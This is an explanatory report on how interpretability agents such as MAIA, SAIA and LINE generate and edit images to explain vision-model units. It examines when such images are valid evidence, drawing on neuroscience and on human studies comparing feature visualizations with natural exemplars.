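# Are the images that interpretability agents generate and edit valid evidence about a vision model's units?

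## How do interpretability agents make and use test images?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which parts of a trained neural network respond to what, and how those responses combine to produce the network's output. An interpretability agent is a program that automates some of this work. It uses a large language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text, to plan and run experiments on another network and explain the results in ordinary words. A vision model takes images as input, so every experiment on one needs images. Since 2024, agents have created many of these images with image-generating software instead of taking them from a collection of photographs, so the reliability of their explanations depends partly on the reliability of the generated images.

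### Units, exemplars and synthetic images

A vision model passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes many numbers from the previous layer's output. A unit is one neuron or channel in a layer, or one of the model's output scores, such as a classifier's score for "vase". A unit's activation is the number it returns for a particular image, and a higher number means a stronger response. In the common convolutional design, a channel returns a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, which researchers have to reduce to a single value. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) pools the whole grid. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) takes the highest value and keeps a map of where in the image the response arose.

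A unit's activation on one image means little without another image to compare it with, because activations have no common scale across units. In ResNet-152, an image classifier that Rott Shaham and colleagues tested, images generated to fit the agent's labels produced an average activation of 7.28 for units in the first layer and 0.78 for units one block further in.

The oldest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large dataset through the model and keep the photographs that activate the unit most. These photographs, called the unit's natural exemplars, are real pictures like those the model will process in use, but whoever collected the dataset decided what they show. If the top fifteen all show dogs on lawns, you can't tell from them whether the unit responds to dogs, fur, grass, or a dog and grass together.

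A feature visualization is made without the dataset. The procedure starts from random pixels, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, and shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it. The update rule is x ← x + η∇a(x), where x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. After many repetitions, the image activates the unit about as strongly as the procedure can achieve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace modern work of this kind to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus devised ways to inspect the filters of an early deep network, and to a series of studies from 2017 in the online journal *Distill*, which argued from feature visualizations that networks contain features people can recognise. The images often look strange because the update rule doesn't require them to resemble anything.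 Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the early ones as unrealistic and hard to interpret.

Agents mostly use two newer kinds of software. The first, a text-to-image model, turns a written prompt into a picture, here called a generated image. Most of these models use diffusion. They are trained on captioned pictures with noise added, and learn to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt at each step. The model fills in details the prompt leaves out, such as the camera angle, background and light, based on what it learned in training. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise is different.

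An instruction-following editor takes a picture and an instruction, such as "replace the dog with a cat", and returns an edited picture. The first of these agents used InstructPix2Pix, which was trained on pairs of before-and-after pictures, each with the instruction for the change. It redraws the whole picture, so it may also change parts that should stay the same. In this report, "agent-made images" are the generated and edited images that an agent requests for an experiment.

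### MAIA, the first such agent

In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA), to their knowledge the first agent able to run experiments on vision models using images. Its core was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images and text. The model first received a manual for a small library of Python functions and a task, such as describing what most activates a particular unit. It responded with a short Python program. An interpreter ran the program and returned the resulting images and numbers, which the model used to write the next program.

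An agent usually starts with photographs. One function runs the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, through the tested model and returns the 15 images that activate the unit most, darkened everywhere except where the unit responded. The agent then drafts a numbered list of hypotheses from these images. The task prompt includes instructions to propose both general and very specific hypotheses, and a warning that a unit may respond to several unrelated things.

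A second function generates images from prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, and a third edits images with InstructPix2Pix. In the manual's example of an edit, the prompt is "a dog standing on the grass" and the instruction is to replace the dog with a lion. As specified in the manual, the editing function generates the dog picture from its prompt, edits it, and returns both versions, so the "before" picture is also a generated image, not a photograph. Under the manual's rules, the agent may not begin an instruction with "remove" and should request a replacement instead, because the editor handled deletions badly.

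Each test image goes through the tested model, which returns an activation and a map of the responsive region. If the images are hard to interpret, MAIA can send them to a new instance of GPT-4V, without the experiment's history, for a description of the highlighted regions. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this step to counter confirmation bias, since a model that has just written the hypothesis "bow ties" is likely to find bow ties. The program then logs its results, and later programs can use only what was logged. MAIA revises its list of hypotheses and repeats the cycle until it is confident enough to give a description and a short label.

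The task prompt includes an instruction to update hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments. Taken literally, this gives the model no reason to change a hypothesis when an image that should have scored high does not, although such failures are the most informative results this kind of experiment can produce. The instruction also conflicts with another in the same prompt, which is to continue until every hypothesis has been proved or disproved.

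In one published experiment, MAIA generated images of a pet in a bow tie and a child in a bow tie. Images like these can help distinguish between explanations of a unit's behaviour. Suppose a unit's exemplars included animals in bow ties. The unit might respond to bow ties or to pets in costume. High activations on both generated images would favour the bow tie, while a high activation on the pet alone would favour the costumed pet, or just the animal. Replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt, the kind of edit MAIA's designers recommend, would test the same wearer without the tie.

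The second experiment added antelope horns to a picture of a horse and compared activation on the two versions. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this a causal intervention, a term they do not apply to looking through exemplars, because any rise in activation can be attributed to the horns. That attribution holds only if the editor changed nothing else, so that the animal, the field and the light are the same in both versions.

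MAIA can also test a whole classifier. Given a prompt to find settings where a class score drops even though the object is still present, it generates pictures of the object in one setting after another. Eight human researchers studied a quarter of the same units with the same functions. They needed a median of seven interactions per unit and up to 39 for the difficult ones, so people, too, sometimes need more than a few pictures to reach a conclusion.

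### OpenMAIA, SAIA and LINE

Lopez Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA built on openly available models, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in detail. The units in that study are the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a vision model's activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, plans the experiments and describes the images. FLUX.1-dev generates images in 25 denoising steps, and a related model, FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, edits them in 15. If the agent has no answer after 25 rounds, it receives a final prompt to conclude.

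Their prompts are stricter than MAIA's about which possible causes a test image should separate. "Dog" is only a starting hypothesis, and the agent has to work out whether shape, texture, colour, one part of the object or the surroundings drive the activation. To test colour, it can recolour an exemplar and check whether the unit still activates. The editing function accepts existing pictures, so the agent can edit a real photograph, which wasn't possible with the editing function in MAIA's manual.

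In other respects, this setup relies less on newly made images than MAIA did. The prompts describe the exemplars as primary evidence, request one to three new pictures at a time, and allow the agent to answer at once if the exemplars seem decisive, so a label may rest on no experiments. The agent must give a confidence score and a one-sentence justification, and the prompt suggests using that sentence to state whether experiments confirmed the hypothesis or only exemplars support it. Because the exemplar photographs take up too much of the small model's context window, the agent reasons from a written summary of the top four.

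*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to explain a model's output scores. Its agent, SAIA, might be given a model that detects vases and look for whatever else in the picture the vase score depends on, such as flowers. SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and experiments much as MAIA does, but it must test its conclusion on new pictures before it may stop.

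The teddy bear example shows a full cycle. After a first round of experiments, SAIA concluded that the tested model detects teddy bears more readily in educational settings. A separate copy of Claude used that conclusion to write two sets of prompts for pictures of teddy bears. The first set placed the bear in an educational setting, the second did not, and everything else varied freely. FLUX.1-dev generated the pictures and the tested model scored them. If the conclusion were right, the first set would have scored clearly higher on average, but it did not. SAIA looked over the pictures and noticed that the highest-scoring ones showed a child handling the bear, whether or not the place looked like a school. It then began a new round of experiments to test "child interaction" as the hypothesis.

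The first conclusion was understandable, because a set of generated classroom scenes will include many children holding toys. The error became clear because enough pictures showed the setting without the child, or the child without the setting, to separate the two. This variety came partly by luck, from details that no prompt had specified. Li and colleagues cap the process at ten rounds and report that most runs end after two to four. If no conclusion passes the threshold by then, SAIA returns the one that best matched the scores. The check tests whether a description of a unit predicts which new images will activate it, and in SAIA those new images are also generated.

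LINE, the system of Zaigrajew and colleagues, strips the design down. It has no editing inside its loop and no free choice of tools, and the language model at its centre, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, never sees a picture. It sees a scoreboard of concepts with a number beside each. The loop runs as follows:

1. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. If "strawberry" and "cherry" both score well, it may try "red fruit".
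2. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of the concept, from a template that asks for a realistic photo and varies the angle and the lighting.
3. The tested model returns the unit's activation for each picture.
4. The concept's score is the mean of those activations, s = (a₁ + … + a₅)/5, and it goes onto the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept to cover the top three. LINE scores that concept too, and the highest-scoring concept on the scoreboard becomes the label. Before the first round, LINE passes photographs from the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the vision model and adds the names of the five best classes and five random ones to the scoreboard. It then generates pictures for those ten and scores them again, so that it doesn't compare activations from photographs with activations from generated images.

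For one unit, number 1255, the board started with ImageNet labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model moved from these towards exercise and arrived at "weightlifting", which scored higher than any of the starting labels. The final summary step produced "table-based exercise", which scored lower, but Zaigrajew and colleagues think it captures the more general pattern. The score is a mean over five pictures, so it favours the concept whose pictures excite the unit most. A unit that responds moderately to a wide range of scenes may therefore get a label for one narrow concept that excites it strongly. The researchers also acknowledge a related limitation for units that respond to several unrelated things, where the loop may find one of them and miss the others.

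LINE is in effect a text-based form of feature visualization. Like traditional feature visualization, it searches for inputs that increase an activation, but it adjusts a phrase instead of pixels and doesn't need the model's gradients. The resulting images look like photographs, or nearly so, which makes them easier to interpret than optimized pixels. It also makes it easier to forget that the images came from a search for high activations.

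Stable Diffusion v1.5 and InstructPix2Pix date from 2022, and by 2026 they belong to an earlier generation of image models. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which studies the related problem of testing vision-language models' explanations of their own answers, uses FLUX.2 and Google's Gemini Image. It also measures whether each edit stayed inside the region it was supposed to change. The agents that explain units use somewhat older models. Stammer and colleagues run compressed versions of the FLUX.1 models. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried FLUX.1-dev but kept Stable Diffusion XL, because the newer model was slower and the higher activations it produced were not statistically distinguishable from those of the older one. Image generation already takes 88% of LINE's computing time. Results from MAIA's original tools are therefore weak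 evidence of what a current editor can do, and a given agent may not have used the better editors now available.

### Combinations that no dataset holds

Generating and editing images takes more work than searching through photographs, which also have the advantage of being real. But things in the world occur together, so the photographs a unit responds to show both the cause of the response and whatever usually accompanies it. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), the project page for MAIA, criticizes methods that label a unit in one pass on these grounds, describing them as good for producing hypotheses but poor at causal explanation. A larger dataset helps only if it includes images in which the cause and its usual accompaniments appear separately.

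Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds whose training images are deliberately biased so that each breed tends to appear against its own kind of background, such as snow or jungle. A unit that responds to a breed will therefore have nearly the same exemplars as one that responds to that breed's usual background. MAIA had access only to images with this bias. It generated images of the breeds in other surroundings, sorted 50 units by whether they responded to the dog regardless of background, and kept 22.

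The prompt also restricted which images MAIA could generate. It listed the five environments that the tested model had been trained on and told the agent to avoid close-ups and people, so that the test images would stay close to the training images. The case was unusually favourable in one way, because the tested model, unlike most vision models, had been trained on generated images. Every image in Spawrious came from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a close relative of the generator that MAIA used.

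Other combinations, such as a horned horse, are missing from every collection because they do not exist. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to edit pictures of ordinary animals so that they had the wrong number of legs, in order to test whether models count the legs in the picture or answer from learned associations with the species. An editor can in principle produce any such picture, but image models fail most often on unusual requests. Some of the Gemini edits drifted back to the familiar form and had to be rejected, and MAIA's editor failed when told to replace a person with a vase.

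## What makes a generated or edited image valid evidence about a unit?

If an agent generates a picture of a child in a bow tie and a unit returns an activation of 7.0, that number is correct for that picture, whatever software made it. Errors come in at the next step, when the agent writes "this unit detects bow ties". That sentence covers a great many images that the agent never ran through the model, most of them photographs. Four conditions have to hold before the activation supports the sentence:

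1. The image shows what the agent asked for.
2. The unit responds to the image as it would to a photograph of the same content.
3. An edited image differs from its original only in the feature that the instruction named.
4. The conclusion reaches no further than the images tested.

### Showing what the agent asked for

MAIA's log stores each activation under the prompt that produced the picture. If the picture doesn't match its prompt, the log contains a false observation, and later experiments build on it. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion v1.5 often attaches attributes to the wrong parts of a picture. If the agent asks for a red cup on a blue table and gets a blue cup on a red table, a unit that responds to red cups returns a low activation, and the log then holds evidence against the correct hypothesis. Such errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong answer. MAIA can inspect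 the picture, whereas LINE's language model receives no pictures and can't catch the mismatch.

Some accurate descriptions are hard to turn into pictures. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores a unit's label by generating pictures from it and running them through the tested model. Labels from MILAN, an older captioning method, included phrases such as "white areas" and "nothing", and they scored close to chance. Kopf and colleagues think the generator's trouble with such phrases contributed a good deal to the low scores. They add that explanations should be understandable to people, so the difficulty also counts against the label. But anyone can understand "white areas", and it may be exactly right for a unit in an early layer, so a low score there could mean either a wrong label or a wrong picture. Zaigrajew and colleagues had the same problem with the concept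 "weighted axis", and they expect trouble in medical and satellite imaging, where good generators may not exist.

### Responding as to a photograph

For a concept c, let P(c) be a set of photographs that contain c, and G(c) a set of images generated from a prompt for c. Write ā for the unit's mean activation over a set. The generator effect is then

g(c) = ā(G(c)) − ā(P(c)), with content held equal.

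If the generated bow ties are larger and better lit than the photographed ones, part of the difference in activation comes from size and light, which are content. Only the difference that remains after matching the content is due to the image being generated. The second condition holds when g(c) is small compared with the differences in activation that the agent means to interpret.

The numbers in this example are invented. They are a unit's mean activations on four sets of images.

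| | With bow tie | Without bow tie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Generated images | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Generator effect | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that compares generated pictures of bow ties with ordinary photographs gets 7.0 − 1.0 = 6.0, which looks like a very strong response to bow ties. The generated pictures without a bow tie make it possible to split that figure:

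6.0 = (3.5 − 1.0) + (7.0 − 3.5) = 2.5 + 3.5

Of the 6.0, the generator accounts for 2.5 and the bow tie for 3.5, so about two-fifths of the apparent response has nothing to do with bow ties. Using the photographs with bow ties to split the 6.0 instead gives 3.0 for each. The two splits differ because, in this example, the generator raises activation by 0.5 more when a bow tie is present.

The mistake would be worse for a unit that doesn't respond to bow ties at all. Such a unit might average 1.0 on photographs and 3.5 on generated images, with or without a bow tie. The mixed comparison would then show a bow tie effect of 2.5 when the true effect is zero. Generated controls, meaning pictures from the same software without the bow tie, would reveal the error because they would also average 3.5.

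The mixed comparison is in regular use. One of the two scores in CoSy is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (ā(generated images) − ā(control photographs)) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs. Any generator effect goes straight into the numerator. Kopf and colleagues did check for one on the output scores of four classifiers, where generated images of a class activated its score only slightly more than photographs did. But training pushes a "coffee mug" score to respond to anything recognisable as a mug. No such pressure acts directly on a unit inside the network, and the benchmark exists mainly to score labels for those.

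LINE avoids the mixed comparison during its search, but its CoSy results still depend on which image generator it uses. It normally uses Stable Diffusion XL, which also generates the benchmark's images. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with FLUX.1-dev instead, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the older labelling methods. The two versions did equally well on a second evaluation that uses only photographs. So the labels were about as good with either generator, and some of the original CoSy score came from LINE and the benchmark using the same one.

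### Changing only the named feature

Comparing a picture with its edited version seems cleaner, since the two share nearly everything. When MAIA edits a picture, the original is also a generated image, so much of the generator effect should cancel. The effect may not cancel when an agent edits a real photograph, because only the edited version has been through the image software. A sham edit controls for this by sending the photograph through the same editor without changing the feature under test.

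Zaigrajew and colleagues used edits to check LINE's labels. They took scenes from Places365, a dataset of photographs of places, and had an image-to-image model remove the object that the label named while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano brought one unit's activation to near zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. In other cases the editing model left part of the object in place or damaged the picture, and they could not tell whether the label was wrong or the artifacts had interfered. Damage to the picture may also have lowered the activations in the successful cases, though this is less of a concern. Removing a different object of similar size from the same scene would help to show whether it did.

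Cruder edits meet this condition better. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered part of a photograph with a 90-by-90-pixel square filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. Every pixel outside the square stays exactly as it was, whereas any editor that redraws the whole picture may change pixels elsewhere. However, few ordinary photographs contain a flat square of colour. An agent therefore often has to choose between an exact edit that looks strange and a natural-looking one that may have altered other things.

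### Concluding no more than the images support

In one published failure, MAIA generated a single underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of its exemplars had. It then stopped experimenting and returned a label specific to that picture. The activation was real, but one picture can't show whether it was caused by the water, the colour blue, the animal in the scene or a chance effect of the starting noise, or whether the unit needs any of them. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it is also a case of concluding too much from one sample.

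The MAIA experiment on dog breeds shows how to limit a conclusion properly. It restricted the test images, and its prompt stated that a unit could count as selective for a breed even if it did not activate on very dissimilar pictures. A verdict of "selective for dachshunds" therefore covers full-body dogs in the five training environments, but not close-ups. Anyone who quotes the verdict without these limits claims more than MAIA tested.

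A label such as "weightlifting" can name something that reliably excites a unit and still account for very little of what the unit does across a dataset, as the results for LINE show. CoSy's other score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than a control photograph does. LINE averages 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The evaluation that uses only photographs measures how well each photograph in the whole dataset fits the label, according to SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, and correlates that fit with the unit's activation. LINE's average correlation is about 0.05, where 1 is perfect, and that was the best of the four methods compared. The two results are compatible because most photographs don't contain the thing the label names, and the label doesn't explain why activation varies among them. SigLIP's fit scores are also a rough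 measure, which probably lowers the correlation.

### Behaviour on photographs, and causes

How much these conditions matter depends on what the agent is claiming. It may be describing how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs, including which ones activate it, how strongly and how often, or claiming that a particular feature causes the unit's response. Zimmermann and colleagues treat the ability to predict the effect of an intervention as central to causal understanding. On that view, someone who knows why a unit responds to a pet in a bow tie can predict how the unit will respond when the bow tie is removed.

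An off-distribution image, one unlike the images the claim covers, can still support a causal claim. In the invented example, every activation on a generated image is at least 2.5 too high, but the bow tie makes a difference of 3.5 among generated images, close to the 3.0 it makes among photographs. When both images come from the same generator, any constant generator effect cancels in the difference between their activations. The error comes from a generator effect that changes when the feature is added, and here that change is only 0.5.

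Sometimes only an off-distribution image can show which feature a unit responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues present MAIA's horse with antelope horns as a test outside the range of real-world images. Because the horns appear on a different animal, the image separates a response to the horns from a response to the rest of the antelope.

The same images mislead when the claim is about ordinary behaviour. To extend the invented example, suppose that the unit's activation averages 5.0 on photographs of lace collars, compared with 4.0 on photographs of bow ties. An agent that compared its generated bow ties, at 7.0, with the lace collar photographs would rank bow ties higher and name the unit after them. A high activation on the horned horse may show that horns matter, but not how often they matter in use, since almost nobody will give the model such a picture.

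A deeper objection applies to causal claims as well. It comes from research on feature importance, which measures how much a part of the input matters by removing it and recording how the model's confidence changes. Inputs with parts missing are unlike anything in training, so critics of the method, including Hooker and colleagues, argued that a fall in confidence might come from either the lost information or the oddness of the input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak for a single trained model. They reason that if someone replaces a word and the prediction changes, the replacement clearly caused the change.

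Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to describe what the model learned, but the change in output partly reflects other things. Suppose a language model is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure the importance of the word "awful", a researcher replaces it with a blank placeholder and subtracts the model's output on the placeholder from its output on the word. The model never saw the placeholder in that training, so its output on the placeholder reflects almost nothing it learned from the data. That output depends largely on what the model was like before the training and on settings such as the random seed.

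In vision, the argument means that a unit's response to a horned horse could be a real causal fact about this network and still reveal little about what the network learned in training. The severity of the problem depends on how unusual the image is. A blank placeholder resembles nothing in the training data, whereas a horned horse is mostly made of familiar fur, grass and sky. Hase and colleagues tested only text classifiers, so their experiments don't measure how large the problem is for images. Their remedy is to include inputs with missing parts in training, which lowered their models' accuracy by 0.7 points on average. An agent examining a finished model can't use this remedy, because retraining would produce a different model.

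### What photographs leave unsettled

Natural exemplars are not a safe default either. They have no generator effect, but they have three other weaknesses. One is that some features occur together, such as dog eyes and dog faces, an example from Zimmermann and colleagues.

Exemplars also cover only a unit's highest scores. MAIA's 15 exemplars are the highest-scoring of 50,000 photographs, or 0.03% of them. Two units could share those 15 and differ on all the others, so the exemplars don't establish a unit's typical behaviour on real images, although MAIA's manual describes them as representing it. The same limit applies to generated images that an agent keeps because they scored high.

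The third weakness is that exemplars depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly this can mislead, using a language model. The researchers ran sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten that most activated each neuron in a random sample. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from three of the collections would each have supported a different, confident label. The Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the Wikipedia sentences began with dates and reported historical events, and the sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

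Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators found a shared pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences, against 14% of lists drawn at random, and the neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. But annotators found patterns just as often, in 82% of lists, when Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the neuron with a random weighted mixture of neurons. A coherent set of exemplars is therefore weak evidence that the unit has one meaning. Random mixtures produce coherent sets partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten in almost any direction tend to be neighbours. The effect may be weaker in vision models, but the advice to repeat the search on several datasets is easy to follow, and MAIA's exemplar tool searches only one.

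### The same dispute in visual neuroscience

Researchers who record from living neurons have argued for decades over whether to use natural or artificial images, and in December 2005 *Nature Neuroscience* published the case for each side. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defended simple artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings. They objected to photographs mainly because features occur together in them, which makes it hard to tell which feature drives a neuron. By their count, researchers had used artificial stimuli to find all five important additions to the standard model of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process vision.

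Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, replied that the goal is to understand how the brain processes stimuli from its natural environment. This requires knowing how neurons respond to those stimuli, which may not be predictable from their responses to simple patterns.

An experiment published that September provided evidence for their side. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They identified the feature, a pattern of light and dark, that each neuron responded to. Then, for every natural image, they built a random pattern with the same overall contrast and the same amount of the neuron's feature. Complex cells, which respond to a feature regardless of which parts are light and which are dark, responded more strongly to it in natural images than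 in the random patterns. Simple cells, whose responses do depend on which parts are light and which are dark, showed no difference.

This is close to a biological test of the second condition, with the relevant content held equal. The kind of image changed the response in one class of cell but not the other, so a check on one type of unit may not hold for the rest. This is another reason not to rely on a check of output scores alone. However, random patterns are much cruder substitutes for photographs than the images a diffusion model produces.

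Recent work suggests that much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, regards natural images as the obvious choice for measuring responses to natural images, and artificial stimuli as the usual starting point for working out the computation behind a response. But neurons deep in the visual system respond to so few images that random patterns almost never include one. Images made by machine-vision software can activate these neurons. Some produce stronger responses than any real scene does, and they expose failures in models of these neurons that natural images miss. However, a claim about ordinary scenes would not cover responses that strong.

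*Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026) gives an example in which the stimulus a researcher needs depends on whether the aim is to find a cell's mechanism or to predict its behaviour outside the laboratory. An analysis of retinal cells' responses to white noise revealed the fine scale at which the cells combine light from neighbouring points. The same analysis with a natural movie did not, probably because natural scenes contain little contrast at that scale. The movie did show that coarser structure, mostly just below the size of the region a cell responds to, is what matters in natural viewing.

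Rust and Movshon accepted natural images for exploring neurons whose workings are unknown, but wanted artificial ones for testing hypotheses about mechanism. They held that success should then be judged by predicting responses to natural images. Interpretability agents already follow the first two steps, starting with photographs and then making images to test their hypotheses. But MAIA and SAIA test their finished descriptions on more generated images instead of natural ones. LINE's correlation across a dataset of photographs comes closest to the final test Rust and Movshon asked for, and LINE's labels look least impressive on that test.

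## Do people predict a unit's responses better from synthetic or natural images?

Rust and Movshon wanted researchers to judge an account of a neuron by how well it predicts responses to natural images. People can take a similar test on a vision model's units. An experimenter shows someone a set of images that strongly activate a unit, then asks which of two new photographs activates it more. Someone who has learned nothing from the images will be right about half the time. Since 2020, researchers have used this method to test whether feature visualizations, which take a lot of computing and tuning, help people predict a unit's responses better than its natural exemplars do.

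### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such comparison on units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They were surprised that natural images did better, because they had included them only as a baseline. They tested InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies images and is used in much of the published work on feature visualization. They made their synthetic images with a widely used method from Chris Olah and colleagues (2017). Each unit was one channel, and its activation was the average over the channel's grid.

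In the main version of the task, participants saw two photographs from ImageNet's validation set in the middle of the screen. One was among the 20 that activated the unit least, and the other ranked between 91st and 110th from the top, out of 50,000. Nine reference images that activated the unit strongly appeared on one side, and nine that activated it weakly appeared on the other. Participants had to pick the central photograph that activated the unit strongly. They answered by clicking a number from 1 to 3 to show how confident they were, and then saw the right answer.

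In some blocks of trials, all the references were photographs. In others, they were all feature visualizations, including the weak set, which was optimized to minimize the unit's activation. The first experiment also had blocks with no references.

Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in that experiment, which covered 45 units from nine layers. They chose correctly on 82% of trials with feature visualizations (±4 points, two standard errors) and 92% with natural exemplars (±2 points), compared with close to 50% without references. People therefore learned a good deal about a unit from feature visualizations, but they made fewer than half as many mistakes with natural exemplars. They were also more often very confident with natural exemplars, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

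A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number and kind of references. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the first experiment online with 260 people and nine of the original units, showing each person only one kind of reference. They recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half as large as the original. They found a difference about twice as large.

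| Experiment | References on screen | Correct with synthetic | Correct with natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | 1 strong | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat, 260 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65% | 84% |

The 64% comes from the results section of Borowski and colleagues' paper; the abstract gives 65%. Between the two laboratory experiments, the score for feature visualizations falls by ten points, while the score for photographs with a full set of references stays almost the same. The experiments used different people and mostly different units, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but 82% looks like the high end of what this method of feature visualization achieves.

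All these scores are also close to the best that people could do, because Borowski and colleagues chose test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range, where the difference should be easiest to see.

### Extra references, expertise and hand-picked units

The second experiment compared four displays, with one or nine strong references and with or without an equal number of weak ones. Adding references of either kind tended to raise scores, more so for natural images than for feature visualizations. Participants scored higher with natural images in all four displays. Weak references let people answer by elimination. If one of the central photographs clearly belongs with the weak set, the other must be the answer. A few participants in the first experiment reported using this strategy.

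Expertise made no significant difference to people's performance, although Borowski and colleagues had expected experts to do better. Ten of the 23 people had experience with convolutional networks and 13 did not, and both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. This result made it reasonable for later studies to recruit members of the public online, which is much cheaper than bringing specialists into a laboratory.

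Critics of feature visualization had suspected that published examples make the method look better than it is, because researchers choose the clearest ones. To check this, Borowski and colleagues included in their first experiment nine units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret, several of them from Olah and colleagues' published selection. People did slightly better on these units than on random ones. The improvement was not significant for synthetic or natural reference images alone, but it was when the two were combined (p = 0.035). On the hand-picked units, people still did better with natural images than with synthetic ones.

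People differed much more in how intuitive they found the synthetic images. Before the main trials, they saw feature visualizations of three hand-picked units beside photographs that strongly activate the same units. They then rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs, using a slider from −100 to +100. The average was close to neutral, but ratings varied widely. By the end of the second experiment, ratings had risen significantly for only one of the three units. Afterwards, a few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling about them was more reliable.

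Natural images were more helpful on average, but results for individual units suggest that they are not the better choice for every unit. For one unit in the first experiment, four of the ten people chose correctly with feature visualizations and nine with photographs. For another, nine chose correctly with feature visualizations and four with photographs. Borowski and colleagues think the less helpful references were too varied in both cases. The counts are noisy because there are only ten answers per unit.

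Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and could not tell how the participants had done it. A correct choice shows that the participant noticed some regularity in the reference images, but they may be unable to name it, and it may not be what drives the unit.

### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

The test images in these experiments were photographs, so natural references may have had an unfair advantage. The natural references and the correct answer came from the same collection and from the same extreme of the unit's response range, so they probably shared more than the feature that drives the unit. This is a more serious concern than photographic style, which alone can't have revealed the correct answer because both options were photographs.

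If a unit responds to feathers, its natural exemplars will mostly show birds, many on branches, and the correct test photograph will probably show another bird. A participant who wrongly believes the unit responds to beaks or branches will still choose correctly. A feature visualization might show only feathers, but a participant who learns the true cause from it will score no higher.

The synthetic reference images also produced activations about ten times as large as the reference photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

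They reply to the charge of unfairness in two ways. First, they argue that natural photographs are the right test because explanations of a network are mainly meant to help people understand how it behaves on natural inputs. Second, supporters of feature visualization have often presented its independence from natural images as a strength, because it supposedly lets the synthetic images show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, people who study those images should predict the unit's behaviour better, but they did not do so on natural inputs.

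This reply is convincing if the goal is to predict which ImageNet photographs will strongly activate a unit, and for that purpose it makes sense to start with natural exemplars. It doesn't show that participants had found the cause of the response, since in the feather example a person can be wrong about the cause and still answer correctly. It also doesn't show how well the advantage would hold on photographs from another source, where feathers might appear without birds. And because no test image was synthetic or edited, the experiments didn't test how well people predict a unit's response to an unusual picture such as a horned horse, which is the kind of prediction an interpretability agent often has to make.

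### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Comments from reviewers and audiences on the first study led Zimmermann and colleagues to design a test of causal understanding. The argument for feature visualizations is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond. If a dog's eye alone raises the activation, the optimized image need not include the face that surrounds the eye in photographs. Someone who has studied such images should then be able to predict how the activation changes when a square covers the part that matters.

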